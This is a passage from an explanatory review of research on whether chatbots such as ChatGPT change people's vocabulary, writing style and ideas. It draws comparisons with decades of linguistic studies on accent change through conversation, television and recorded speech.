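In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw six cartoon pictures and questioned the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to find out which one it was describing. After guessing and learning the answer, the participant recorded a spoken description of the correct picture. Each of the nine words was relevant in four rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot never to repeat a participant's synonym, so someone who asked about a cup would get an answer about a mug.

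Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Next, without the chatbot, they described three pictures aloud for an imagined future player. The pictures showed the same objects, actions and qualities in new scenes. Finally, participants chose between the two synonyms for each of nine more pictures. The table compares people whose chatbot had used a given word with people whose chatbot had used its synonym, averaged over all the words.

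| Stage | Used the word if the chatbot had used it | Used it if the chatbot had used the other word | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% | 44 |
| Spoken descriptions of new pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% | 36 |
| Choice between the two words | 63% | 37% | 26 |

The two percentages in a row need not add up to 100, because a speaker could use both words or neither. The differences come from unrounded figures. For the last stage, Yakura and colleagues report only the 63% and a gain of 13 points over chance. The 37% is the remainder, because participants had to choose one of the two words. Calculated like the other rows, the effect is 26 points, so the 13-point figure understates the shift in people's stated preferences.

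About four-fifths of the difference from the game remained after the puzzles. It appeared for nouns, verbs and adjectives alike. Before the final choice, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496 had spotted the pattern, so the other 481 were presumably not copying it to please the researchers. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can change which familiar word people say a few minutes later, to somebody else, about something new.

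### Is that entrenchment?

A three-minute break is a short test of whether a change in word choice lasts. Participants spent it on number and shape puzzles, so they didn't hear anyone say "cup". Outside the laboratory they would, and under the error-driven account, each "cup" they heard would move them back towards their old habit. Yakura and colleagues describe the result as "only an early signal" of entrenchment.

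The test also closely resembled the game, since participants were on the same website, describing the same style of cartoon for someone who had to pick it out of six. They may have treated "mug" as the right word for this game. The naming agreements Brennan and Clark studied can't fully explain that, because participants were no longer addressing the partner who had introduced the word. But Kaschak's follow-up is a reason to test people in a different task as well as after a longer delay.

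During the game, participants described 12 pictures aloud, so many of them had already practised saying the chatbot's words. Exposure to a word and practice using it can both help it last, but someone who only reads a chatbot's answer gets just the exposure. The experiment had no group that played the game without describing the pictures, so it can't show how much of the effect depended on practice.

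Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which both words are common and neither is noticeably more formal, which keeps the comparison clean. Nearly every adult English speaker already knows "mug" and "cup", and many use both, so switching between them takes no effort. Someone who starts saying "delve" in conversation, however, may sound pompous or machine-like to friends. The experiment shows how easily a chatbot can influence a choice between two equivalent words, but it is much weaker evidence about words that carry a social meaning.

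The chatbot in the game also differed from most chatbots in sticking to one word and avoiding the participant's alternative. Blevins found that ChatGPT tends to repeat its users' nouns, so ordinary use probably puts less pressure on people to change any one everyday word, but does so over many more conversations.

The final choice is the experiment's strongest support for Yakura and colleagues' interpretation. If people had said "mug" only because it came to mind first, showing them both words side by side should have removed most of its advantage, but more than half remained. However, a word can seem better simply because someone has seen or heard it recently, and many participants had just said it again themselves. The evidence supports a brief shift in preference that could be the start of entrenchment, but confirming that would require checking which word the same people used a week later.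 Yakura and colleagues propose entrenchment as one mechanism behind the increased use in podcasts of words typical of ChatGPT, which would require an effect lasting far longer than three minutes.

### Essays a week after ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did wait a week, although they mainly studied what students learned. In spring 2025 they brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, into supervised computer rooms. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly assigned students to rooms that allowed AI or rooms that banned it. In the rooms that allowed it, every computer had a ChatGPT account already open, and about 70% of the students used it.

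About a week later, 205 of the students came back and wrote a 20-minute essay on a different question about the same topic, without AI or any other help. They hadn't known about the second essay in advance. Supervisors saw no one break the rules in this session, and no student admitted to it, which makes the second essay a good sample of unaided writing.

Contractor and Reyes ran both sets of essays through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. In the first session, Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text from students without AI, and 22.2 percentage points more from students with access. In the second session, the groups differed by 0.7 points, which chance could easily produce. Given the statistical uncertainty, any lasting increase in flagged text was probably under three points.

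The same students' later essays got somewhat better marks. Raters with advanced degrees and a language model scored them from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.38 points higher on writing style and clarity, or 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between students). Contractor and Reyes had named clarity in advance as a secondary measure. Their primary measures, the overall rating and an average of all five qualities, both improved by 0.24 standard deviations, but these gains fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gain in clarity is therefore promising but far from certain.

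The pattern of marks suggests that any improvement in the students' clarity came from knowing the subject better, rather than from learning ChatGPT's prose style. In the first session, the largest gain was in organisation and structure (0.31 standard deviations), and the gain in use of evidence was small (0.16). A week later, the gain in organisation had halved to 0.15, and the gain in evidence had grown to 0.35. ChatGPT can organise an essay on the spot, but a student writing alone can only use the evidence she remembers, and people tend to explain a topic more clearly when they understand it. In both sessions, the similarity between essays on the same question was also almost identical with and without AI.

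The results depended on how students had used ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes found from the conversation logs that 61% of users mainly asked for explanations, 9% had ChatGPT do the work, and 27% did both. In the first session, Pangram flagged 21.3% of the text from students who asked for explanations and 85.7% from those who delegated. The delegators' essays scored 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later they scored 0.14 below. Only a handful of students delegated everything, and they chose to do so, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, the drop is what one would expect if these students hadn't absorbed ChatGPT's wording.

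People who let a language model write for them may barely register the text. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83% of people who had written with a language model could not recall a sentence of the essay they had just produced. The text could still influence them in some ways, since people with amnesia pick up grammatical patterns from sentences they can't remember. But the result suggests that people can produce an essay with a model without getting the repeated practice that entrenchment needs.

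### Why the essays and the picture game can both be right

The two experiments don't contradict each other, though people kept the chatbot's words in one and lost them in the other. The 22.2-point difference that disappeared came mostly from words ChatGPT had put into the essays itself. It had written or edited part of the first essays and wasn't used for the second ones, so the difference could disappear without anyone forgetting anything.

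The experiments also measured different things. Yakura and colleagues counted nine specific choices, so they could detect a change from "cup" to "mug". A detector classifies a whole stretch of text as human or machine-written, and good detectors are designed to avoid flagging human writing. A student who had picked up "crucial" and a few extra "-ing" clauses would still write mostly like herself, and Pangram would probably classify her essay as human. The Pangram result is therefore good evidence that students did not start writing whole passages in ChatGPT's style, but weak evidence about whether they picked up single words.

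More than 80% of Middlebury's students already used AI before the experiment, so any habit they had picked up over the previous two years would be present in both groups and would cancel out in the comparison. The experiment measures what one more session of up to 35 minutes adds, which may be very little for people who have had hundreds. Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text from students without AI, and Contractor and Reyes mention chatbots' influence on people's own style as one possible reason, alongside false alarms and cheating.

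The week's delay may also matter, since participants in the picture game might have returned to "cup" a week later too. Neither experiment tested this, but a combined one could. Researchers would have a chatbot use randomly chosen variants in ordinary tasks over several weeks, then collect unaided writing and speech in a different setting a week after the last session. A quicker step would be to count how often each student in the existing essay study used words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in the second session, and compare the groups. That would be a more sensitive test than the detector, although 205 short essays contain few examples of any rare word.

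### Ideas after a month without ChatGPT

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave people more exposure and a longer delay. They had 61 students in China do creative tasks every day for a week, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object or proposing new features for a product. On days two to six, half the students worked with ChatGPT and the others worked alone. On day seven and again on day 30, everyone worked without ChatGPT.

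The ChatGPT users produced more original and more useful ideas while they had it, but that advantage was gone by day seven. Their ideas still remained more alike than those of the students who had always worked alone. Liu and colleagues measured similarity with software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match, with 1 as the highest score. On day one, average similarity was 0.35 in the group that would later use ChatGPT and 0.36 in the other. On day 30, it was 0.39 for the former users and 0.33 for the other group.

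This is the longest delay among these experiments, and ChatGPT still had an effect on people's ideas after they lost access to it. The software would rate two students' answers as similar if both suggested using a sponge as a plant pot, even if they shared no sentence pattern or unusual word. The former users may have learned which kinds of answer ChatGPT gives to such tasks and then given the same kinds themselves. That would be a lasting effect on what people say, but it isn't evidence either way about whether their wording changed.

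The difference on day 30 is also small, at 0.06, while similarity in the group without ChatGPT ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 on days two to six. The software scores many pairs of ideas, but they all come from 61 students, and each student's ideas appear in many pairs. Liu and colleagues write that the groups did not differ in creativity on day 30, but one of their tables shows that the former ChatGPT users scored significantly higher on originality.

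Contractor and Reyes found no such convergence in their students' essays, which several differences between the studies could explain. Their students had one session with ChatGPT instead of five. They also wrote about carbon capture from a shared reading, which makes everyone's text fairly similar to begin with, while short lists of ideas leave more room for a chatbot to narrow the range.

Other researchers have tested professionals after withdrawing an AI tool, mostly to see whether their skills had improved. In an experiment by David Autor and colleagues (2026), summarised by Contractor and Reyes, senior patent lawyers who had worked with an AI drafting assistant did better on later work without it, but junior lawyers did not. Customer-support agents who work with AI also appear to learn from it, and their messages grow more alike while they use it. These results concern the quality of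 unaided work, and a lawyer can learn to draft a better patent claim without picking up any of the assistant's typical vocabulary.

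## How far do accents shift after contact with other people?

The chatbot experiments lasted from a few minutes to a month, which is too short to show whether small changes in conversation add up to a lasting habit. Linguists have followed people's accents for much longer, sometimes for decades, and their research provides some of the best evidence of what happens to people's speech after years of talking to others who speak differently. It applies only indirectly to written chatbot answers, which have no accent to copy.

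### Two kinds of accent transfer

*Accent transfer* happens when people carry pronunciation habits from one language, dialect or group of speakers into another. The most familiar form is a foreign accent, in which a person's first language affects how they pronounce a second. Thai words don't end in consonant clusters like the "st" in "best", and a Thai contestant on the British TV show *Big Brother* dropped the final "t" or "d" from English words like these almost every time.

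Speakers can drift towards the accents of the people around them, as when a Scot who moves to London starts to sound a little like a Londoner. In 1997, Michele Sancier and Carol Fowler reported on a native speaker of Brazilian Portuguese who also spoke English and travelled between Brazil and the United States. They measured *voice onset time*, the delay between the release of a consonant such as "p" and the start of vocal-cord vibration. English speakers have a long delay, which listeners hear as a puff of air, and Portuguese speakers have a short one. After several months in the United States, her delays were longer in both languages than after several months in Brazil. Her surroundings had affected even her first language, but the change was not permanent and depended on where she had been living most recently.

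### Repeating a recorded voice

Psychologists study the beginnings of such drift with *shadowing*. Participants read words aloud, then repeat each word immediately after hearing a recorded voice say it. Researchers compare the participants' two versions by measuring the sounds or by asking listeners which version is closer to the recorded voice. The participants' pronunciation usually shifts towards that voice, even though nobody tells them to imitate it.

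Stephen Goldinger found in 1998 that people who shadowed speech with an altered pitch shifted their own pitch in the same direction. They imitated rare words more than common ones. This fits theories in which people store a memory of every instance of a word they hear, because a new instance has more influence when there are fewer earlier ones. In other shadowing experiments, people shifted their vowels and lengthened the puff of air after "p".

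In *Implicit phonetic imitation is constrained by phonemic contrast*, Nielsen (2007) had 39 American students read a list of words aloud, listen to a recorded speaker without responding, and then read the list again. The speaker's delay after "p" was normally 72 milliseconds, but Nielsen had edited the recordings to make it 40 milliseconds longer for one group of students and 40 milliseconds shorter for the other. The students' own delays averaged about 65 milliseconds.

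Students who heard the long delays lengthened their own, including in "p" words that weren't in the recordings and in words beginning with "k". They had picked up a general way of pronouncing such consonants. The students who heard the short delays didn't change theirs, so hearing a pronunciation wasn't always enough to make people copy it. Nielsen's explanation is that a shortened "p" starts to resemble "b", and speakers avoid blurring a distinction that separates words. Another possibility is that the long delays were easier to notice.

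Social attitudes matter too. Molly Babel and others have found that people imitate a speaker more when they feel positively about that speaker, as Schertz (2025) recounts in *Individual uniformity in phonetic imitation*. In a 2020 study by Cynthia Clopper and Ellen Dossey, participants who heard a speaker from the American South moved towards several features of the Southern accent but avoided its best-known one, the pronunciation of "my" as something like "mah". They avoided it less when the researchers explicitly asked them to imitate. People can evidently hear and produce a stereotyped pronunciation but still avoid it, and they may also avoid words that mark a text as machine-written.

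Schertz found that people who copied the recorded "p" more than average also tended to copy "t" more. But how much they copied consonants predicted how much they copied vowels only when they were imitating on purpose. If unprompted copying of words works similarly, someone who has picked up one of a chatbot's habits may be no more likely than anyone else to pick up a different kind of habit.

### From one conversation to a changed accent

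Many linguists think accents change through these small shifts. The idea goes back to the nineteenth century, and Peter Auer and Frans Hinskens call it the *change-by-accommodation* model. In this model, two people move slightly towards each other's speech when they talk. If this happens often enough, the shifts accumulate, and a speaker keeps the new pronunciation when talking to other people. It spreads through the community as more people go through the same change.

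Some versions of the model treat the process as automatic, so every conversation makes the speakers more alike. In others, the shifts depend on social motives, as in Howard Giles's accommodation theory.

Shadowing supports only the first step. The second depends on how much of each shift survives until the next conversation, which a one-session experiment can't measure. Suppose that a woman moves to a new town, and that each day's conversations close a tenth of the remaining gap between her vowels and her neighbours'. Overnight, her speech slips back towards its old pattern and keeps only a fraction *k* of the total shift. Her morning pronunciation will eventually settle where the overnight loss cancels out the daily gain:

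share of the gap closed = 0.1*k* / (1 − 0.9*k*)

If she keeps 10% of her shift overnight, she will never start a day with more than about 1% of the gap closed, however long she stays. If she keeps 90%, that limit rises to about 47%. She will end up sounding like her neighbours only if nothing fades. A researcher who recorded her on her first day would see the same shift of one tenth in every case. These numbers are invented, but they show why a strong effect in conversation doesn't guarantee a lasting one.

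### Three months in the Big Brother house

Sonderegger, Bane and Graff (2016), in *The medium-term dynamics of accents on reality television*, tested the second step on contestants in the ninth British season of *Big Brother*, broadcast in 2008. The contestants came from many parts of Britain and several other countries. They lived in one house for up to 93 days, talking to one another all day, with almost no access to the outside world. If accents converge automatically, theirs should have converged during the season.

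The contestants regularly went alone into a "diary room" to talk to an unseen "Big Brother". Sonderegger and colleagues used only these recordings because they wanted each person's ordinary pronunciation, not the adjustments people made while talking to a housemate. The clips contained about 14.5 hours of speech from 21 contestants. To study change over time, they analyzed the 12 contestants who had stayed more than 50 days, who produced 86% of the speech.

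The linguists tracked five features: voice onset time, the dropping of a final "t" or "d" in words like "best", and the vowels in "goose", "strut" and "trap". For each speaker and feature, they compared four statistical models: no change, a steady trend over the season, fluctuation around a constant average, and fluctuation combined with a trend. The models also controlled for influences such as speech rate and neighbouring sounds.

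Pronunciation fluctuated from one recording to the next in 66 of the 69 combinations of speaker and feature (96%), counting voice onset time separately for sounds like "p" and sounds like "b". Some of this may have come from changes in mood or style, and different people played Big Brother on different occasions. But even though the speakers were in the same room and talking for the same purpose, hardly anyone's accent stayed fixed from day to day.

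Sonderegger and colleagues write that trends over weeks or months occurred in 43.48% of cases, which they describe as a minority. However, their counts for the individual features add up to 39 of the 69 cases, or about 57%, and 43.48% is the proportion without a trend. The result also depends on how vowels are counted. The linguists took two acoustic measurements of each vowel and counted it as having a trend if either measurement did. When counted separately, only about two in five of all the measurements showed a trend. Steady change seems to have been common but far from universal, and nobody checked whether it lasted after the contestants went home.

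These trends mostly didn't bring people's accents closer together. Some contestants moved in different directions, and others showed no trend. The strongest evidence for general convergence came from one of the two measurements of the vowel in "goose". Three speakers approached a similar value in the second half of the season, but the other nine showed no trend on that measurement. The four contestants from northern England pronounced "strut" with a vowel like the one in "put" all season, and their vowel never overlapped with the others'.

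One pair did converge. Luke, from northern England, and Rebecca, from the West Midlands, became friends early on, admitted on day 37 that they were attracted to each other, and were then inseparable until Rebecca left on day 51. Their speech became more alike across all the features, especially during those last two weeks, and most of the movement was Rebecca's. She began dropping her final "t" and "d" much less often, and ended up dropping them even less than Luke did. Any two of the 12 contestants might converge on one feature by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the linguists picked this pair for their close relationship and the two converged on several features. Although this is only one couple, a 2012 study of five pairs of college roommates by Jennifer Pardo and colleagues had a similar result. Convergence was modest after three and a half months, and one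 pair showed much more of it than the others.

Frequent conversation therefore isn't enough to make adults sound alike within three months. Sonderegger and colleagues suggest that a strong social bond may be necessary too. They also consider that television contestants may have wanted to sound distinctive, and that three months may be too short. In studies of people who moved to another dialect region, accents had changed more widely after one or two years than after three months.

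Contestants also differed in how much their speech varied overall. Across the features, Rebecca's speech varied most and Lisa's, from northern England, varied least. Randomly shuffling the data would produce differences this consistent only about three times in 10,000. In McGill University's *The “reality” of accent change*, Sonderegger suggests thinking of people as "changers" and "non-changers". This is compatible with Schertz's finding that there is no general talent for unprompted imitation, because a person's speech can vary a lot without moving towards anyone in particular.

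### Accents over decades

Adults who stay in one place mostly keep their accents, even when the community around them is changing. In Montreal, French speakers were replacing an "r" made with the tip of the tongue with one made at the back of the mouth. Gillian Sankoff and Hélène Blondeau compared recordings of the same 32 speakers made 11 years apart, and reported in 2007 that 72% had stayed about the same. The rest had moved toward the community by using more of the new "r", which is some support for the change-by-accommodation model.

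Moving abroad doesn't necessarily change a person's accent much. In 2003 Annik Foreman examined recordings of six Americans who had settled in Australia, with each person's recordings spanning 10 to 27 years. Five of them had changed little or not at all on six features of pronunciation.

An adult's accent can change considerably. Jonathan Harrington and colleagues analysed 50 years of Queen Elizabeth II's radio addresses and found that her vowels had shifted significantly, often in parallel with changes among other English speakers. The recordings are easy to compare because the speaker, the occasion and the kind of text stayed much the same. They can't show why her accent changed, though, and one famous person's case can't show how common such changes are.

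Some changes in speech come with age rather than contact. Wagner and Sankoff (2011), in *Age grading in the Montréal French inflected future*, followed 60 Montreal speakers between 1971 and 1984. French speakers can express the future with a verb ending, as in "je mangerai" ("I will eat"), or with the verb "go", as in "je vais manger" ("I'm going to eat"). The second form has been becoming more common in Quebec for at least 150 years, but two-thirds of the speakers used the first form more as they aged, against the community's trend. Adults' grammar is evidently not fixed, but a researcher who compared only the earliest and latest recordings of a few people could easily mistake the effect of age for the influence of other people. A long-term study of chatbot users without a comparison group would have the same problem.

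### Why children sound like their friends

Children's accents change much faster than adults', and often shift toward other children's speech rather than their parents'. *Creating a New Town koine* (Kerswill and Williams, 2000) studied this in Milton Keynes, a town that the British government began building in 1967 around a few small towns and villages north-west of London. Most residents had come from elsewhere, so the children grew up hearing a mixture of accents. In 1991 the researchers recorded 48 children aged four, eight and twelve, and each child's main caregiver, nearly always the mother.

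The clearest example is the vowel in "goat". Young people in the area were pronouncing the end of it further forward in the mouth, so that "coke" could sound like "cake". The four-year-olds used these forward pronunciations in about 44% of the words the researchers examined, the eight-year-olds in about two-thirds, the twelve-year-olds in 72%, and the caregivers in about 41%. The comparison with adults is rough, because the children did tasks such as naming objects, while the adults were interviewed. But the children all did the same kinds of task, and their use of forward pronunciations clearly rose with age.

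There was no significant relationship between how far forward children and their caregivers pronounced the vowel. How well a child fitted in with other children was a better guide. The twelve-year-olds with the most forward vowels were sociable, and the boys among them were popular at school. Those with the least forward vowels included two boys with few friends and a shy girl whose strict religious group kept her away from popular culture. However, one girl whose vowel was also less forward got on well with her schoolfriends. These descriptions cover only ten children, so they only suggest a pattern.

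A boy called James shows how quickly a child's accent can change. At four he spoke with the Scots accent of his parents, who had moved from Perth. When the researchers recorded him again about 18 months later, he sounded like the southern English children around him, even though the family returned to Scotland every holiday and his grandmother often came to stay. He now pronounced the "th" in words like "three" as "f" every time. His mother always used "th", and at four he had mostly done so too.

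Children's accents shift more than adults' partly because children can restructure their pronunciation and grammar more easily. The ability to learn a native-like accent seems to decline earlier than other language skills, and much of the difference between children and adults has appeared by about age 16. Older children also want to belong among their friends, and sounding like them is one way to do that, whereas very young children are closely attached to their parents. Adults usually bring a settled identity to a new place, so they have less reason to change how they speak.

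Parents still have some influence. In Milton Keynes, children from London families more often used a London pronunciation of the vowel in "thought". James's accent at four came from home, and the two children whose "goat" vowel was furthest from the local one were both four-year-olds with Scottish parents. A new town may also exaggerate the influence of friends, because the parents had no shared accent to pass on. Kerswill and Williams compared Milton Keynes with Reading, an older town where most of the families in their study had local roots. Teenagers in Reading had also mostly abandoned the old local pronunciation of "mouth", but a few still used it occasionally, while none of the Milton Keynes teenagers did. Children can therefore speak very differently from their grandparents even where families haven't moved.

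For chatbots, this means that a child's friends may affect the child's language more than how much the child or the parents use one. A habit could spread to classmates who had never used a chatbot if it became normal among a group of twelve-year-olds, but it might disappear if only a few of them had picked it up from reading.

### What an accent shift in the laboratory can predict

Nearly everyone's pronunciation shifts a little in a short experiment, but only some people's accents change over months, and fewer still over years. The average immediate shift is therefore little help in predicting who will keep it. The average can also hide differences between people. If 28% of people permanently changed a habit by 20 percentage points and the rest didn't change, the average change would be 5.6 points, which on its own would look like a slight effect on everyone.

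Another reason for caution is that pronunciation in the *Big Brother* house fluctuated from day to day. One recording before an experiment and another a week later could easily differ because the person was having an unusual day. Random assignment, as in the mug-and-cup experiment, protects the comparison between groups, because daily fluctuations should balance out in a large enough sample. Identifying which individuals really changed would take recordings on several days before and after exposure.

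In an experiment reported in *Reassignment of consonant allophones in rapid dialect acquisition* (German, Carlson and Pierrehumbert, 2013), Americans spent a week deliberately imitating a Scottish speaker. Such a task can show what adults are able to learn, but not whether they would use the accent with their friends. Similarly, asking someone to write like ChatGPT would test her knowledge of its style, but reveal little about how much of it she had picked up in her own writing.

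Evidence from accents may, however, understate how much a chatbot could change people's vocabulary. Linguists generally regard pronunciation as one of the least flexible parts of an adult's language. Vocabulary changes sooner, even in children. Jack Chambers found that Canadian children who had moved to England learned to say "queue" for "line-up" before they learned British pronunciations. An adult who has kept the same vowels through 20 years in Australia may well have adopted dozens of Australian words. The fact that accents didn't converge in three months is therefore weak evidence that chatbot words won't spread, but it does show that constant contact can leave more deeply rooted habits of speech largely unchanged.

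## Can television or a synthetic voice change how people speak?

The *Big Brother* contestants and the children of Milton Keynes spent their days among people they could talk with. Most people also listen to voices on television and radio, which can't reply to them. If those voices change how people talk, someone can pick up a pronunciation without ever talking to a person who uses it. A voice chatbot, such as ChatGPT in its voice mode, is an intermediate case because it isn't human but does reply to what the user says.

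### Why linguists doubted television

Nobody disputes that the media spread words. In *Talk the Talk?*, the Toronto linguist Jack Chambers describes a seven-year-old, Luc, who told his father "you got punk'd" at dinner. The word came from *Punk'd*, an MTV show that pranked celebrities. Luc had never watched it because it was on too late at night, but his brother and sister had. Chambers expects most such words to disappear with the fashion that spread them.

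But Chambers argued in 1998, and repeats in this essay, that there is no evidence of the media spreading sounds or grammar. If television made people sound alike, regional accents should have faded during the broadcast era, but many became more different. William Labov observed this divergence in the speech of Black residents of inner-city Philadelphia, who heard standard American English on television and at school for up to eight hours a day.

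Chambers also points to "uptalk", the habit of ending a statement with the rising tone of a question. It spread through most of the English-speaking world within a few decades, though he says no national newsreader used it. His last example is Vincent, a hearing boy whose deaf parents used sign language with him. They encouraged him to watch television to learn to speak, but he didn't start speaking until he was exposed to ordinary conversation at three.

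These cases rule out a very powerful effect. Hours of standard speech don't automatically make people sound standard, and television evidently couldn't teach Vincent a first language. But he had no accent for television to alter, so his case is little evidence on whether it could slightly change the speech of someone who does. Stuart-Smith argues in *The view from the couch* that the sceptics were disproving an old idea of the media, in which passive viewers simply pick up the language of broadcasts. Linguists outside the English-speaking world have been more willing to credit broadcasting with some influence. German researchers attribute part of the decline of regional dialects to radio, and two studies in Brazil found that people who watched or followed more television used more standard grammar. A similar study in Italy found no such link, and most of these researchers regard the media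 as one cause among several, alongside schooling and people moving around more. To detect a smaller effect, researchers had to measure both viewing and speech in the same people.

### EastEnders in Glasgow

In *Television can also be a factor in language change* (2013), Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues studied this question in Glasgow. Young working-class people there had begun to use pronunciations that British listeners associate with London, although few had much contact with Londoners. One possible source was *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in a fictional part of east London. It had about 18 million viewers an episode at the time.

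The researchers recruited 36 adolescents and 12 adults from one inner-city district. They recorded each person reading a list of words aloud and then chatting with a friend, with no researcher in the room. Questionnaires and interviews covered friends, school, hobbies, television, and relatives in England. The 2013 paper concentrates on the use of "f" for the "th" in "think" and of a vowel like the one in "good" for the "l" in "milk". In the wider project, the researchers also studied "v" for the "th" in "brother".

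*Some data on television as a factor in accent change* (Stuart-Smith, 2007) gives the frequencies. The ranges in the table cover boys and girls in three age groups, and adult men and women.

| Pronunciation | Adolescents, word list | Adults, word list | Adolescents, conversation | Adults, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "f" in "think" | 46–66% | 0–1% | 22–55% | 1–2% |
| Vowel for "l" in "milk" | 73–79% | 27–39% | 18–32% | 15–20% |
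| "v" in "brother" | 6–22% | 0–2% | a handful of cases | – |

The adolescents used the new sounds more when they read aloud, though people's speech usually becomes more standard when they read. Stuart-Smith, in *Bridging the gap(s)*, suggests that they were performing a little for the university researcher. The older Glaswegian "h", as in "I hink", is hard to produce while looking at the spelling "think", so "f" was the obvious way to sound non-standard.

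The researchers then looked for what predicted the new sounds. The best predictor was the sound's position in the word. In conversation, for example, "f" was much more likely at the end of a word, where the local "h" never occurs. The adolescents' social lives came second. Those who disliked school, bent the uniform rules or went out at weekends tended to use the new sounds more. Strong engagement with *EastEnders*, such as naming it as a favourite programme or having a favourite character in it, came third, ahead of contact with friends and relatives in England.

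The 2007 analysis gives odds ratios for using the new sounds, with the other factors in the model held constant.

| Pronunciation and task | Measure of engagement with *EastEnders* | Its odds ratio | Odds ratio for contact with relatives in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| "f", word list | Favourite programme | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| "f", conversation | Source of favourite characters | 1.4 | no clear link |
| Vowel for "l", word list | Liking it and criticising soap characters | 6.3 | 1.2 |
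| Vowel for "l", conversation | Favourite programme or characters | 2.0 | no clear link |
| "v", word list | Watching or liking it | 8.7 | 1.8 at most |

The two columns of odds ratios are not strictly comparable. Favourite programme is a yes-or-no measure, but the contact measure combined seeing relatives and talking to them, so its ratio probably covers only one step on a longer scale. Still, the link with *EastEnders* appeared for all three sounds, while the link with contact was less consistent.

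Adolescents who watched more television in general used "v" less, and programmes from northern England or abroad had no link or a negative link with the new sounds. This makes it less likely that the *EastEnders* result simply reflects liking television. The University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change* (2013) stresses that exposure alone was not enough and that friends mattered much more than any programme.

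### How far to trust the Glasgow result

The study can't show that *EastEnders* changed how the adolescents spoke. The project's final report, *Contributory factors in accent change in adolescents*, acknowledges that adolescents who already used these pronunciations may have been the ones who chose to watch programmes set in London. Something the questionnaires missed, such as an admiration for Londoners that the adolescents would not admit to, could also have led to both the viewing and the pronunciations.

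The second year of the project adds to the doubts. The researchers went back to 23 of the younger adolescents and found that their use of "f" had not changed much. But in a first analysis of television habits alone, those who named *EastEnders* as their favourite programme now used "f" less than the others. Greater use of "f" was instead linked to two other London programmes, *The Bill* and *Only Fools and Horses*. Favourites had also changed a good deal over the year. Years of viewing could still influence an accent, but a favourite that changes so quickly is a poor measure of them.

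The researchers tested many measures of television habits for each sound, and different measures were significant in different models. With so many measures, some would have correlated with the new sounds by chance. The sample was also small. The analysis of "f" in the word list used 756 spoken words, but each person gave only one answer to a question such as what their favourite programme was, so the evidence about television comes from 36 adolescents.

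The largest odds ratio in the table, for the link between "v" and television, depended on one boy. He used "v" in about 80% of the words where it was possible, compared with about 10% for the others. He was also keen on London programmes and named Walford, the fictional setting of *EastEnders*, as a real place. When the researchers left him out, the link disappeared. The 2013 paper covered only the other two sounds, "f" and "l", so this result doesn't directly undermine its findings.

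The adolescents were not consciously copying the programme either. The researchers showed the boys a picture of a leading *EastEnders* actor and asked them to say some words as he would. The boys changed their pitch and voice quality but mostly missed his consonants, and only one placed the actor in London. One said he had a "sore throat accent". Most of the adolescents disliked the London accent, and those who watched more *EastEnders* liked the accent less. Some also used "f" more often than several of the characters did. The researchers found no television catchphrases in 18 conversations, and even in the group that talked about television most, only about 7% of the words were about it.

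Any influence the programme had, then, did not come from viewers imitating it or finding London speech attractive. Stuart-Smith argues that the media speed up changes already under way. Linguists had occasionally heard these sounds in Glasgow since the 1950s, and local teenagers already associated them with being tough and streetwise. Seeing characters use them in emotional scenes may have strengthened such associations. The same teenagers' vowels showed no sign of London influence, which fits the idea that television can only help a change that has already begun. If this is right, a chatbot would be more likely to speed up the spread of a word people were already adopting than to introduce a pronunciation nobody around them used.

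### Learning from a person and from a screen

Experiments with infants give a clearer comparison between live and recorded speech. Infants under about ten months can distinguish sounds in many languages, but they gradually lose this ability for languages they don't hear. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes a 2003 study in which Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu tested whether late exposure could prevent this loss. They gave infants from English-speaking homes 12 sessions of Mandarin between the ages of 9 and 10 months. Infants who had sessions with a live Mandarin speaker could afterwards distinguish Mandarin sounds that others their age could not. Infants who watched the same sessions on video or heard only the audio showed no such benefit.

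According to *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing*, a live partner who responds to the infant plays an important role in Kuhl's explanation. Unlike a video, a voice chatbot also responds, but it isn't in the room with the listener and doesn't look at them. The experiment changed responsiveness, physical presence and gaze together, so it can't show whether responsiveness would be enough without a human being.

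Infants can learn some things from recordings. Infants of 8 to 10 months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds picked up foreign musical rhythms from a CD at home. A live partner may therefore help only with certain kinds of learning. Infants learned words from *Baby Einstein* videos only when a parent interacted with them during the viewing.

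The infants were learning to hear sounds, and nobody measured how they later spoke. Adults also learn differently. *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant speech perception* notes that adults who move to another country don't learn its sounds robustly from exposure alone. Recordings can briefly shift an adult's pronunciation, as they did for Nielsen's students, but *PyPhonPlan* (2026) notes limited evidence that such shifts outlast the task.

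### Do people match talking machines?

People adjust their speech towards that of machines in some respects. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (Székely, Miniota and Hejná, 2025) cites experiments in which participants moved closer to the pitch, loudness or speaking rate of animated characters, virtual tutors and robots. Michelle Cohn, Georgia Zellou and colleagues published the robot study in 2023. How closely people match a machine can depend on how polite and human it seems. Other researchers have reported that people match the speech of Amazon's Alexa from one turn of a conversation to the next.

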